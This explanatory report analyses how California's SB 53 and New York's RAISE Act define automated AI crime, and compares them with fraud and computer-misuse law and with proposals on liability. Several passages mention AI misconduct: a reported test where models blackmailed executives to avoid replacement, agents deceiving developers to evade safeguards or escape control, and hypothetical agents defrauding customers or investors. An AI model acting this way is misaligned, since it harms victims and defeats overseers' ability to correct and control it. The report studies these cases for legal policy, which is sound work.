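The slow adoption of AI on criminal forums fits their view, but the behaviour of capable attackers fits it less well. Hospitals and power companies adopt new tools slowly because a mistake could be disastrous, and Bengio and colleagues pointed out that the lack of standard quality checks holds back defenders but not attackers.

Defenders have the same tools. Bengio and colleagues reported that one AI system found 77% of the flaws planted in real software for a competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. A software company that finds a flaw first can fix it for every customer. *A Mythos moment?* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, says that frontier AI strengthens defence but that the costs may favour attackers. It expects the outcome to depend on who can get the best tools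 and the computing power to run them.

The amount of harm may depend more on timing than on the tools themselves. More than 100 signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in an open letter of a "limited window" to prepare, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*. Both companies sell the models that defenders would use, so they have an interest in urgency. Halstead and Righetti's median respondent thought that giving vetted defenders a new model four months before everyone else would reduce the risk from worms, but several respondents doubted that four months was enough. *The AI Security Landscape*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, called the threat real but conceded that cyber risks are "easy to sensationalize and overstate".

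A further objection applies only to spread-out losses. Stolen money still exists, and a bank, an insurer or a court can sometimes return it or make up the loss, but nobody can do this for someone who died because a hospital's systems were down. The FBI's total for 2025 is also less than a tenth of one percent of American economic output, and a country can absorb a loss of that size but not a week without power.

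Fraud victims often don't get their money back, as the low reimbursement rate for scams on Zelle shows. People over 60 reported $7.7 billion of losses in 2025, up 37% in a year, according to HSToday. They lost $352 million of the $893 million that the FBI linked to AI, according to AARP, an organisation for older Americans. Many of them have little time to earn the money back. These losses are a strong reason to act against fraud, but not a reason to classify it with biological weapons. The catastrophic label is much easier to defend for a destructive attack on many systems at once.

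### Acting before the evidence is in

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the state's frontier AI bill, *SB 53* (2025), counted widespread harm by malicious users among the less established and more speculative risks. It then quoted the first International AI Safety Report, from January 2025, on the "evidence dilemma" that governments face. Measures taken early may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if a government waits for proof, a sudden jump in what AI can do may leave no time to prepare.

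A catastrophic loss could come from either a destructive worm or millions of small frauds. A government that waited for conclusive evidence of the danger from a worm would get it only when the disaster happened. It might never get such evidence about the frauds, because the data are too poor to reveal a gradual increase even afterwards, according to Lukosiute and colleagues. They suggested watching for earlier signs, such as AI-written code in malicious software and changes in the number of people whom fraud operations hire.

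Relying on forecasts is unsafe because the capabilities may arrive sooner than expected. In the GovAI survey, which ended in January 2026, the median expert expected AI to give moderately skilled hackers elite exploits in 2031, and the median forecaster expected it in 2029. Anthropic had developed Claude Mythos by the time Halstead and Righetti published in July, and the two found it hard to rule out that a freely downloadable model of that level, without safeguards, would already be enough to give such hackers elite exploits.

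The California committee described SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach". The bill requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and all frontier developers to report serious incidents, but it does not prescribe how safe a model must be. The state will have imposed some paperwork on a few rich companies if the danger turns out to be exaggerated. Publishing a plan does not by itself stop an attack, but if the danger is real, officials will at least have more information than they had in 2025.

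## How do frontier AI laws define it?

California and New York define automated crime in the same words, as one of three ways a frontier model could cause a catastrophe. The model must act "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and its conduct must be either a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. Theft includes "theft by false pretense", so the definition covers fraud. The harm must amount to more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damaged or lost, in a single incident. The other two ways are giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and evading the control of the developer or user.

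California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces its text. New York's version, in the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators reached the shared wording through a series of drafts that began in February 2024:

| Version | Human involvement | Crimes | Size of harm | Single incident? | Link to the developer |
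| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047, introduced February 2024 | Model acts "autonomously" | Any Penal Code violation | At least $500 million | Not required | Harm much more difficult to cause without the model |
| SB 1047, final, August 2024 (vetoed) | Limited oversight, intervention or supervision | Any Penal Code crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Mass casualties or at least $500 million | Not required | Model, and developer's handling of it, caused or materially enabled the harm |
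| RAISE Act, June 2025 | No meaningful intervention | Any penal-law crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence | At least 100 people or $1 billion | Not required | Developer's use, storage or release caused or materially enabled the harm, with an extra test if another person inflicted it |
| SB 53, July 2025 | Limited intervention, but no limit for cyberattacks | Extortion, theft, serious or violent felonies, and cyberattacks | More than 100 people or $1 billion | Single incident, scheme or course of conduct | Developer's activities materially contribute |
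| SB 53, enacted September 2025 | No meaningful oversight, intervention or supervision | Cyberattacks, murder, assault, extortion and theft | More than 50 people or $1 billion | Required | Developer's activities materially contribute |
| RAISE Act, amended 2026 | Same as enacted SB 53 | Same | Same | Required | Same |

### SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The original clause, which *On the Proposed California SB 1047* quotes, applied if a model acting "autonomously" did something that would break the Penal Code if a person did it, and so caused $500 million or more in damage. The clause was unchanged in the April print of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Since the Penal Code covers everything from murder to minor offences, the clause depended almost entirely on the amount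 of damage rather than the type of crime. Deaths didn't count towards that amount, so an agent that killed many people but damaged little property would have come under the bill only through a catch-all for threats of "comparable severity".

The harm also had to be significantly harder to cause without such a model. When judging this, a developer had to include abilities that appeared only after outside experts modified the model to bring them out.

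In *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024), the policy writer Dean Ball called the idea of models that break the law autonomously "the stuff of science fiction, codified in law". He put the damage at tens of millions of dollars, but the bill's threshold was $500 million. The conduct no longer looks like science fiction, since an agent ran the JadePuffer attack after a person set it up. But no agent is known to have done $500 million of damage by itself.

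Ball's other objection, that no one can easily guarantee that criminals won't misuse a general-purpose tool, has held up better. But the bill did not quite require one. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a developer that could not rule out a dangerous ability could still train the model if it first put safeguards in place.

Asterisk's *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?* argued that the threshold was so high that it excluded phishing and scams. That is true of any single scam, but the crime clause did not specify whether the $500 million had to come from one incident. The neighbouring clause on cyberattacks expressly allowed "a single incident or multiple related incidents". A regulator could have argued that thousands of frauds by the same model counted together towards the threshold.

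By June, the bill covered mass casualties as well as financial damage, but only if the model's conduct would be a "serious or violent felony", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). California law has fixed lists of these felonies, which include murder, robbery and arson but not ordinary fraud. This draft would therefore not have covered an AI version of a scam compound, however much money it stole.

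The final text, which the California Legislature passed in August 2024, covered fraud again because it included any Penal Code crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, as well as soliciting or aiding such a crime. It also replaced "autonomously" with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision", which fits delegated crime better. An agent working for a fraudster is arguably not autonomous, because it is pursuing her goal, but her involvement is limited.

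A separate clause on hacking covered only attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power or water systems. It applied even if a person carried out every step, as long as a model had provided "precise instructions" for the attack.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security, and that it lacked an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. His veto message, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted at length a year later, did not single out the crime clause.

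### New York's first version

The bill the New York State Senate passed in June 2025 copied SB 1047's test for crimes almost word for word, citing New York's penal law instead of California's Penal Code. It required "no meaningful" human intervention where SB 1047 had required "limited" involvement, and it doubled the financial threshold to $1 billion. It had no separate clause for cyberattacks, but New York's penal law includes computer offences, so an agent that broke into a network by itself could still have met the definition.

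When another person inflicted the harm, the bill treated the developer's activities as the cause only if those activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of them, and better design, security or safety procedures could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

This rule fits awkwardly with the crime clause. If a person contributes enough to the crime to count as inflicting the harm, the model has probably acted with meaningful human intervention, so the clause doesn't apply. The rule would have mattered more for weapons, where a person might use a model's advice to build and release one. In delegated crime, a developer might still have argued that the fraudster who started the agent had inflicted the harm. The rule could not have helped with undirected crime, where there is no such person to blame.

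### How California narrowed SB 53

Wiener's second attempt was SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarised the version of 8 July 2025, which was broader than the final law in several ways. That version covered a model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", regardless of how much humans were involved. It also covered extortion, theft and serious or violent felonies that a model committed with limited human intervention. The losses could arise from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct".

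Amendments in early September removed the words "scheme, or course of conduct", which was probably the most important change for fraud. At the average loss in investment-scam complaints to the FBI, criminals need about 8,500 victims to take $1 billion. A regulator could have treated 8,500 thefts by one gang's agents as a single scheme under the July text, but under the enacted law they look like 8,500 incidents, each far below the threshold.

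The law does not define "incident", so someone could argue that thousands of agents started by one command are a single incident. The drafting history weakens this argument, because courts often infer that legislators who delete words meant to change the law. A destructive worm is much easier to describe as one incident, even if it damages thousands of companies.

The amendments also moved cyberattacks into the same clause as the listed crimes, so the limit on human involvement now applies to them. The July definition covered a hacker who uses a chatbot to write some of his code and then runs the attack himself, but the enacted one doesn't. The enacted clause is wider than SB 1047's in that it doesn't require the target to be critical infrastructure. It also doesn't define "cyberattack". The test of whether the conduct would be a crime if a human had done it applies only to the four listed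 crimes, so a court would have to decide what counts as a cyberattack without it.

The limit on human involvement became stricter when "limited" became "no meaningful" and "intervention" became "oversight, intervention, or supervision". The longer list makes the clause narrower because, on the most natural reading, all three have to be missing. If the fraudster reads a summary of her agent's work every evening but never changes anything, she isn't intervening, so the agent could have met New York's 2025 definition. But she is arguably supervising it, which would put the same scheme outside the enacted definition. No one has yet tested in court how much attention makes supervision "meaningful".

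The list of crimes also changed. Murder and assault replaced the wider category of serious or violent felonies, which had included arson and kidnapping. "Theft by deception" became "theft by false pretense", the established name for the offence in California. The main change that widened the definition was to the casualty threshold, which fell from more than 100 to more than 50.

In its September analysis, the committee said the bill's recent amendments were meant to address opponents' concerns. It described the changes to the definitions only as "narrowing and refining" and gave no specific reason for removing schemes. After the veto, Newsom had convened a group of experts who advised legislators to focus on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from older technology such as search engines. The committee justified including these kinds of harm by arguing that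 each listed ability would previously have required expert knowledge.

That is convincing for weapons and sophisticated cyberattacks, but not for theft by false pretense. People with no special training have always been able to lie to get money. AI mainly offers a fraudster cheaper labour. A definition based on that risk would have kept the words "scheme, or course of conduct", because fraudsters with cheap labour do their damage through many small thefts.

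### New York adopts the same words

The 2026 amendment replaced New York's original definition with California's. The law firm Morrison Foerster confirms in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* that the two laws now define catastrophic risk the same way.

The amendment made the crime clause much narrower. The original would have covered reckless or grossly negligent crimes, such as some forms of manslaughter, but the new list contains only murder, assault, extortion and theft. The amendment also added a single-incident requirement. The law now explicitly covers cyberattacks, but only those without meaningful human involvement. The borrowed wording doesn't match New York's criminal law very well, since the state's main theft offence is larceny and extortion is one form of it. A court would have to work out which New York offences correspond to the list.

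A requirement that the developer's activities "materially contribute" to the harm replaces the test for an intervening person. This seems easier to satisfy than the old three-part test, but a large developer may still argue that someone else was responsible.

Both states also replaced the term "critical harm", used in SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act, with "catastrophic risk". Critical harm meant a disaster that had happened or might happen, while catastrophic risk means a "foreseeable and material risk" of one. A developer may therefore have to assess automated crime before any agent has done damage on that scale. Neither law specifies how likely a risk must be to count as material, so two companies with the same evidence could reach different conclusions.

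### What the definition excludes

The enacted laws exclude four things, three of which the California committee listed as late additions to SB 53.

The first exclusion covers risk from information that a model provides if much the same information is publicly accessible from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). This mostly affects the clause on weapons, where the danger may lie in what the model tells someone. It should matter less for the clause on crime, which is about what a model does. An agent that breaks into a server with a published technique has produced public information, but it has also carried out the attack. A developer would have a weak argument for relying on the exclusion in such a case.

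The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. A lawful military cyber operation run by AI could therefore cause enormous damage without counting as a catastrophic risk under state law.

A further exclusion covers harm from a frontier model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. For example, a criminal might use a model to translate the ransom note for a conventional worm. The worm would have done the same damage with a badly translated note, so the developer would not have to treat this as a catastrophic risk from its model.

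Finally, a fall in the value of equity, such as a company's shares, does not count as damage to or loss of property. Without this rule, a modest theft from a large listed company could pass $1 billion because investors sold their shares in response. Both laws define property as "tangible or intangible property", but they don't specify whether that includes income a company loses while its systems are down. Most of the estimated cost of the Jaguar Land Rover attack was lost production, so whether lost income counts could determine whether a similar attack by an AI agent would reach the threshold.

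### What developers have to do

SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act would have prohibited a company from releasing a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so the definition would have helped determine which models could be released. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act contain no such ban, and neither sets a level of risk at which a company must stop.

The main duties apply to large frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained a frontier model and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. They must publish a frontier AI framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. The framework must explain, among other things, what abilities the company would consider dangerous, how it would respond to them, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased models from theft.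 If the company significantly changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

A large developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results when it releases a new frontier model. Smaller frontier developers only have to publish basic information, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. The framework and the release reports are public, but companies may remove trade secrets and details that could endanger security, and must keep the complete versions for five years.

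The states differ mainly in how they handle incidents and enforcement:

| | California, SB 53 | New York, amended RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after determining, or having good reason to believe, that it happened |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
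| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No |
| Registration | None | Large developers file a statement at least every two years and share the office's costs |

The duty to report incidents covers little automated crime. A developer must report harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, which most naturally means harm as large as the definition requires. It must also report a loss of control, but only if someone dies or is injured. If an agent escaped its user's control and stole $200 million, the developer would probably not have to report the theft unless the agent had also deceived the developer to get around safeguards, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

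Earlier versions of these laws would have produced more warnings. The July text of SB 53 covered any loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property", with no minimum amount. New York's 2025 bill covered a model that acted without a user's request, if this gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. Legislators removed both provisions, which weakens laws meant to give the government early evidence, because small thefts that a model commits without being told to would probably be among the best warnings of large ones. Developers may still report such thefts voluntarily, and members of the public can also report incidents.

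California's whistleblower protection fills a small part of the gap. It protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. For this purpose, the law applies the same definition of automated crime to all of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those below the computing threshold.

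Only large frontier developers face penalties for failing to publish a required document, making a false statement about catastrophic risk, failing to report an incident or breaking their own framework. The state's attorney general alone can sue for these penalties. A developer that published a sound framework, followed it and reported the incident on time would have met its duties under either law, even if its model committed a crime that caused $5 billion in losses. It might still be liable to the victims under other laws.

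The penalties are small for large developers, since $1 million is at most 0.2% of their annual revenue. SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the limits would have been $10 million and $30 million, the same as the maximums in New York's 2025 bill.

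The definition may also be slow to change. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions of frontier models and their developers, not to the crime clause. New York's new office can suggest changes to any part of the Act in its annual reports, which start in 2028.

### Federal bills and the European code

State definitions could lose their force if Congress passes a law that overrides them. SB 53 expressly gives way to federal law where the two conflict. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Its requirement for public safety frameworks used the same $500 million revenue threshold as California, according to ArcaMax. But it would have blocked, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according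 to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought that overriding state laws so broadly would make it do more harm than good.

On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four cosponsors introduced the draft's provisions on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act (the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*). The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported that the bill would require large developers to publish transparency reports and undergo independent audits. California had considered requiring audits from 2030 but dropped the requirement from SB 53.

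Congress could also go further than either state. For example, requiring government approval before release would be stricter than anything in SB 53. Making developers liable for unintended harm to third parties could cover some undirected crime directly. Under such a rule, customers whom an agent billed for work nobody had done would have a claim based on what the model did to them, and it might not matter whether the same act by a human would be theft.

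In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the think tank CSIS sees an emerging consensus on requiring companies to adopt and publish safety frameworks. Rules can still differ on which dangers those frameworks must cover. The safety chapter of the European Union's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), for example, names four risks that companies following it must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It has no separate category for crimes that an AI commits without human involvement.

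The code still covers much of the same conduct. Its cyberattack category includes models that help people carry out attacks, as the July 2025 version of SB 53 did. Its manipulation category concerns deception aimed at large populations or important decision-makers, so it might include mass fraud, although theft is not its main subject. The code also applies to more models, because the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Under the code, a European regulator could ask about a mass fraud by AI agents without first deciding whether it was a single incident or whether anyone had been supervising the agents.

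## How does it differ from existing offences of fraud and computer misuse?

A fraudster who sets an agent to send false invoices is already committing a crime in the United States and Britain, however much of the work she leaves to the agent. Existing offences cover most delegated crime, but they are much harder to apply to undirected crime, because an offence needs a guilty person and there may not be one. The clauses in California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act cover both kinds without making anyone guilty of an offence.

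### What prosecutors have to prove

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law* (2023) lists seven kinds of conduct it prohibits, including obtaining information, damaging computers, trafficking in passwords and making extortionate threats. The text of the Act on govinfo specifies a state of mind for each. Computer fraud requires accessing a computer without authorisation "knowingly and with intent to defraud". Damaging a computer is a crime if someone knowingly sends harmful code intending to do damage, or if they intentionally break in and then cause damage recklessly or even by accident.

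The invoice fraudster may not have violated this Act, because she deceived people without breaking into their computers. Prosecutors would charge her with wire fraud, which the Congressional Research Service describes as knowing or willing participation in a scheme to defraud using interstate wires. Sending an email can count as using the wires. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison, or 30 if the fraud affects a bank. Prosecutors don't have to prove that any company paid, because the scheme itself is the crime.

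Britain also has separate laws for hacking and deception. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function, intending to get access to a program or data and knowing that the access is unauthorised, even if the attempt fails. The Fraud Act 2006 covers anyone who dishonestly makes a false representation, knowing that it is or might be untrue, in order to gain money or property or to cause someone a loss. Nobody has to be deceived. The Act expressly includes false statements submitted to a machine, but it has no equivalent rule for false statements that a machine makes.

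Two treaties make such offences more similar across countries. The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001 requires its members to criminalise illegal access, interference with data and systems, and computer-related fraud. The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, covers much of the same conduct. Its fraud article also covers deceiving a person through a computer system, whereas the Budapest article concerns tampering with data or the system itself. Neither treaty requires states to punish these acts unless someone commits them intentionally.

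Someone who uses an agent still falls within these definitions. A hacker who tells an agent to break into companies may never learn which ones it targeted, but under Britain's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* his intention needn't relate to any particular computer, program or data. Section 3 of the Act, which covers impairing a computer, treats causing an act to be done as doing it. American federal law has a similar rule for anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be an offence if he performed it himself.

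Courts have long reached the same result through the doctrine of innocent agency. A poisoner who sends a child to deliver the poisoned drink is guilty of murder, and the child is guilty of nothing. A court could treat an AI agent like the child, or as a tool. Either way, a fraudster who tells her AI agent that false invoices are genuine is still liable for the fraud.

Some offences extend to people who supply criminals. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act* guidance covers section 3A, on making, supplying or obtaining articles for use in computer crime. A supplier is guilty if they intend that use or believe it is likely. This is the British offence closest to an AI developer's position, but it isn't a close match, because knowing that some of a hundred million customers are criminals is different from believing that any given customer is likely to be one.

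### An offence and a risk category

A prosecutor uses the definition of wire fraud to convict someone. A large developer uses the definition of catastrophic risk to work out what its safety framework has to address, whoever the criminal might turn out to be. The table compares the crime clause with the two existing offences most like it:

| | CFAA, intentional damage | Computer Misuse Act, section 3ZA | Crime clause in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act |
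| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whom does it address? | Anyone | Anyone | Mainly large frontier developers |
| When does it apply? | After an attack or attempt | After an act that did serious damage or created a significant risk of it | Before a model's release, and at intervals afterwards |
| What state of mind does it require? | Knowingly sending code and intending damage | Knowing the act is unauthorised, and intending serious damage or being reckless about it | None on the developer's part |
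| How large must the harm be? | Any damage, with longer sentences from $5,000 | "Serious", with no figure | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion, in one incident |
| What is the maximum sanction? | Usually 10 years for a first offence, or life if someone dies | 14 years, or life in the gravest cases | $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million in New York, for breaking the developer's duties |

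The scale of the harm only partly distinguishes automated AI crime from existing offences, because Britain already has an offence that covers catastrophic hacking. Parliament added section 3ZA to the Computer Misuse Act in 2015 to deal with unauthorised acts that cause, or create a significant risk of, serious damage to human welfare, the environment, national security or the economy of any country. A hacker who recklessly endangered a power supply could therefore be guilty even if the supply was never interrupted.

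American prosecutors can also count harm more broadly than the new clauses allow. The CFAA provides for longer sentences once losses reach $5,000 in a year, compared with the $1 billion threshold in SB 53, and prosecutors may add together losses from a related course of conduct affecting several computers. The CFAA also expressly counts revenue that a victim loses while its service is down. California's legislators removed "course of conduct" from SB 53 and left it unclear whether lost income counts. Prosecutors could therefore add up the losses from thousands of small break-ins by one gang's agents, while a developer assessing risk could count each break-in separately.

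The bigger difference is that causing serious damage is the crime under section 3ZA, whereas presenting a catastrophic risk doesn't violate SB 53. Its penalties are for breaking duties such as publishing reports. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law doesn't require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk even after finding one in a model already in use. That is an accurate reading of the text, although a company must keep any promise to reduce such risks that it chose to put in its framework.

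The older law also gives victims little help against the developer. They can sue a hacker under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in some cases, but the Act does not allow claims for negligent software design. Someone who lost money to an AI agent would have to rely on other law, such as product liability, to sue the company that trained the model.

### Which human?

Murder, assault, extortion and theft all require a particular state of mind (mens rea). In California, theft by false pretense means knowingly deceiving an owner to get property, which the owner hands over because of the lie. The law has no settled way to decide what an AI model knows or intends. SB 53 avoids this problem by covering conduct that would be one of these crimes "if the conduct had been committed by a human", in the wording quoted by the California State Assembly.

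The phrase leaves open whose knowledge and purpose to imagine. The human might be someone in the agent's place, with the information it had and the goal it was pursuing, or might be the person who set it to work. The two readings give different results in three versions of a billing scheme:

| What happened | Is it theft, judged by someone in the agent's place? | Is it theft, judged by the person who set it to work? |
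| --- | --- | --- |
| A building firm's agent has records showing that nobody did the work, and bills customers anyway to raise receipts | Yes | No |
| The firm's agent mistakes a list of quotes for a list of finished jobs, and bills for them | No | No |
| A fraudster tells her agent that her false invoices are genuine, and it sends them | No | Yes |

In the first version, a clerk who had those records and sent those bills would be a thief, and the firm's owner would have known nothing about it. In the third, the clerk would be innocent if they had believed the fraudster, and the fraudster would be the thief.

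The wording favours judging the model by the mind of someone in the agent's place. The clause covers what a model does without meaningful human supervision, so it would be odd to use the mind of a person who wasn't watching. But this reading excludes the third version, which may be the most common in practice. In Squire's marketplace test, about four-fifths of the payments came in conversations where the model had shown no sign of recognising a scam. On a strict reading, a fraudster could keep her scheme outside the definition by lying to her agent as well as her victims. A court could avoid that result by borrowing from the doctrine of innocent agency and attributing her knowledge to the agent.

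Judging only the outward conduct would treat an honest mistake as theft, though it would be simpler. The bills in the first two versions could be identical, and the customers lose the same amount, so a regulator would need the agent's records to tell the two apart.

*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes weighing a set of factors to decide when the law should treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose. It draws on experiments in which agents persisted with goals and formed new strategies. Similar evidence would help in the building firm's case. Billing a customer would look like a mistake if the agent cancelled the bill as soon as the customer queried it, but much more like theft if the agent invented a job number to get the bill paid.

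Extortion raises a further difficulty because it involves obtaining something of value through threats. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that recommends law reform in England and Wales, describes a test of 16 advanced models in a fictional business. Some models blackmailed executives when told that they, the models, would be replaced. An employee who did this to keep a job would arguably be obtaining something of value, the salary. A model has no salary, so whether its blackmail would count as extortion may depend on how much of a human's circumstances, such as earning a salary, the regulator assumes when imagining a human in the model's place.

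These problems would be serious in a criminal trial, where a prosecutor has to prove every element of the offence. They matter less to a developer assessing risk in advance, which can test whether its model will send false bills both when it has the facts and when the user lies to it. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same hypothetical, describing agents whose actions would be illegal if humans performed them. The paper is about designing agents to obey the law, which a designer can aim for without settling whether an agent has a guilty mind. The uncertainty would matter most after a disaster, when a company might argue that the event fell outside the definition and that it had no duty to report it.

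### When nobody is guilty

The doctrine of innocent agency doesn't apply to the first version of the building firm's case, because it requires a guilty person who acts through an innocent one, and no one at the firm is guilty.

The Law Commission discusses a very similar example, in which a company uses an AI system to handle all its messages to investors. The system learns that investors are more likely to sign agreements when it makes false statements about the company's products, and it sends such statements without anyone checking them. A person who knowingly or recklessly misleads investors in this way commits an offence under the Financial Services Act 2012.

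The company didn't know about the statements. To prove recklessness, a prosecutor would have to show that the company knew of the risk of false statements and unreasonably took it. This could be hard if the company had tested the system well and the risk had seemed remote. If the prosecutor failed, there would be no crime, even though investors had signed agreements because of false statements.

This gap narrows once someone notices what the agent is doing. If the building firm's customers complained in March about bills for work nobody did, and the firm left the agent running until June, its managers could hardly deny knowing of the risk. Recklessness is therefore a workable basis for prosecuting small thefts that go on for months, but a poor one for a single catastrophe, because managers may have no warning before it happens.

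Computer offences leave a wider gap, because they mostly cover recklessness about the damage but not about the break-in. The CFAA punishes reckless damage only when the offender intentionally accessed the computer without authorisation. Under sections 3 and 3ZA of the British Act, the offender must know that the act is unauthorised. If a company carelessly releases an AI agent that breaks into a hospital's network, the company's staff have probably committed none of these offences, even if they knew such a break-in might happen. If patients died, English prosecutors could consider gross negligence manslaughter, which doesn't require intent to harm.

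Charging the company instead of its staff doesn't solve the problem. The Law Commission says a company is generally guilty only if a court can attribute a relevant person's acts and state of mind to it, or if a special rule makes it liable for a crime by someone associated with it. One such rule is Britain's offence of failing to prevent fraud, in force since September 2025, which applies to large organisations when their employees, agents or other associates commit fraud for the organisation's benefit. An AI agent isn't a person in law, so its false bills wouldn't count as an associate's fraud.

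The Commission doesn't assume that such gaps need filling, since plenty of harm already leads to no criminal or civil liability. The building firm's customers could also recover money they had paid for work nobody did, even if nobody had committed a crime. Civil negligence covers more than most crimes do, but it also has limits. In another of the Commission's examples, a household robot injures an infant after passing an enormous number of safety tests. A court could find that some injury was foreseeable, even if nobody could have predicted how it would happen. The makers would still not be liable if they had taken all reasonable precautions.

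The paper proposed no reforms. According to Whittaker's list in *Future Law Reform*, the Commission's next programme of work, announced in September 2025, included projects on product liability and automated decisions in the public sector, but none specifically on criminal liability for AI.

### Judging the user by what was reasonable

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose that the law stop looking for a guilty mind in such cases and presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a human's liability would depend on purpose, knowledge or recklessness, they would judge the people who design, maintain and use the program by whether those people acted reasonably. The building firm would then be liable if it had been careless in choosing the agent, setting its goal or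 supervising it, regardless of what its managers knew about the bills.

They argue that the best reason for the law to consider states of mind is to protect human freedom. People might avoid lawful and valuable activity, such as criticising a politician, if an honest mistake could make them liable. An AI program has no such freedom to protect and can't be frightened into silence. They add that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an artificial one, which is a strong point against the building firm. If a human clerk had sent the bills, the firm could hardly have escaped all responsibility by pointing out that it had left him unsupervised.

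The argument is convincing as a basis for compensation but much weaker as a basis for imprisonment, and Ayres and Balkin apply it in detail only to defamation and copyright. The defendant in a criminal trial would be the firm's manager, who, unlike the AI, can lose his freedom. He might avoid using helpful agents if a careless instruction could make him guilty of theft. Objective standards suit developers better, because a company can pay damages and change its training methods. SB 53 also places duties on developers regardless of their intent, but unlike Ayres and Balkin's proposal, it doesn't require reasonable care in designing a model.

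### Punishing the AI

In 2015, Swiss police seized an automated shopping program called Random Darknet Shopper. Artists had given it $100 in bitcoin each week to buy things from an online marketplace and send them to a gallery, and its purchases included Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. The police later returned the program and everything it had bought except the Ecstasy. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) consider this a fairly simple case because prosecutors could in principle have charged the people who funded the program and put on the exhibition.

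They then suppose instead that the program was meant to buy necessities for student rooms, learned from users to interpret "necessities" more broadly, and bought Ecstasy in a way its developers could not reasonably have foreseen. They call this a "Hard AI Crime", in which a machine in effect commits the crime and no identifiable person acted with criminal culpability. The building firm's agent might qualify, at least until someone complained.

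Gabriel Hallevy, whom Abbott and Sarch call perhaps the best-known defender of punishing AI, argues that anything that meets all the requirements of an offence can be guilty of it. He points out that courts convict companies, which have no minds or bodies of their own. Abbott and Sarch accept much of this. They think convicting an AI could deter people and express society's disapproval, and that punishment could mean switching the system off, reprogramming it or imposing costs on those who made or used it. But they conclude that the legal upheaval and confusion would outweigh the benefits, and they worry that punishing AI could lead to giving it rights. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law for people, together with wider civil liability.

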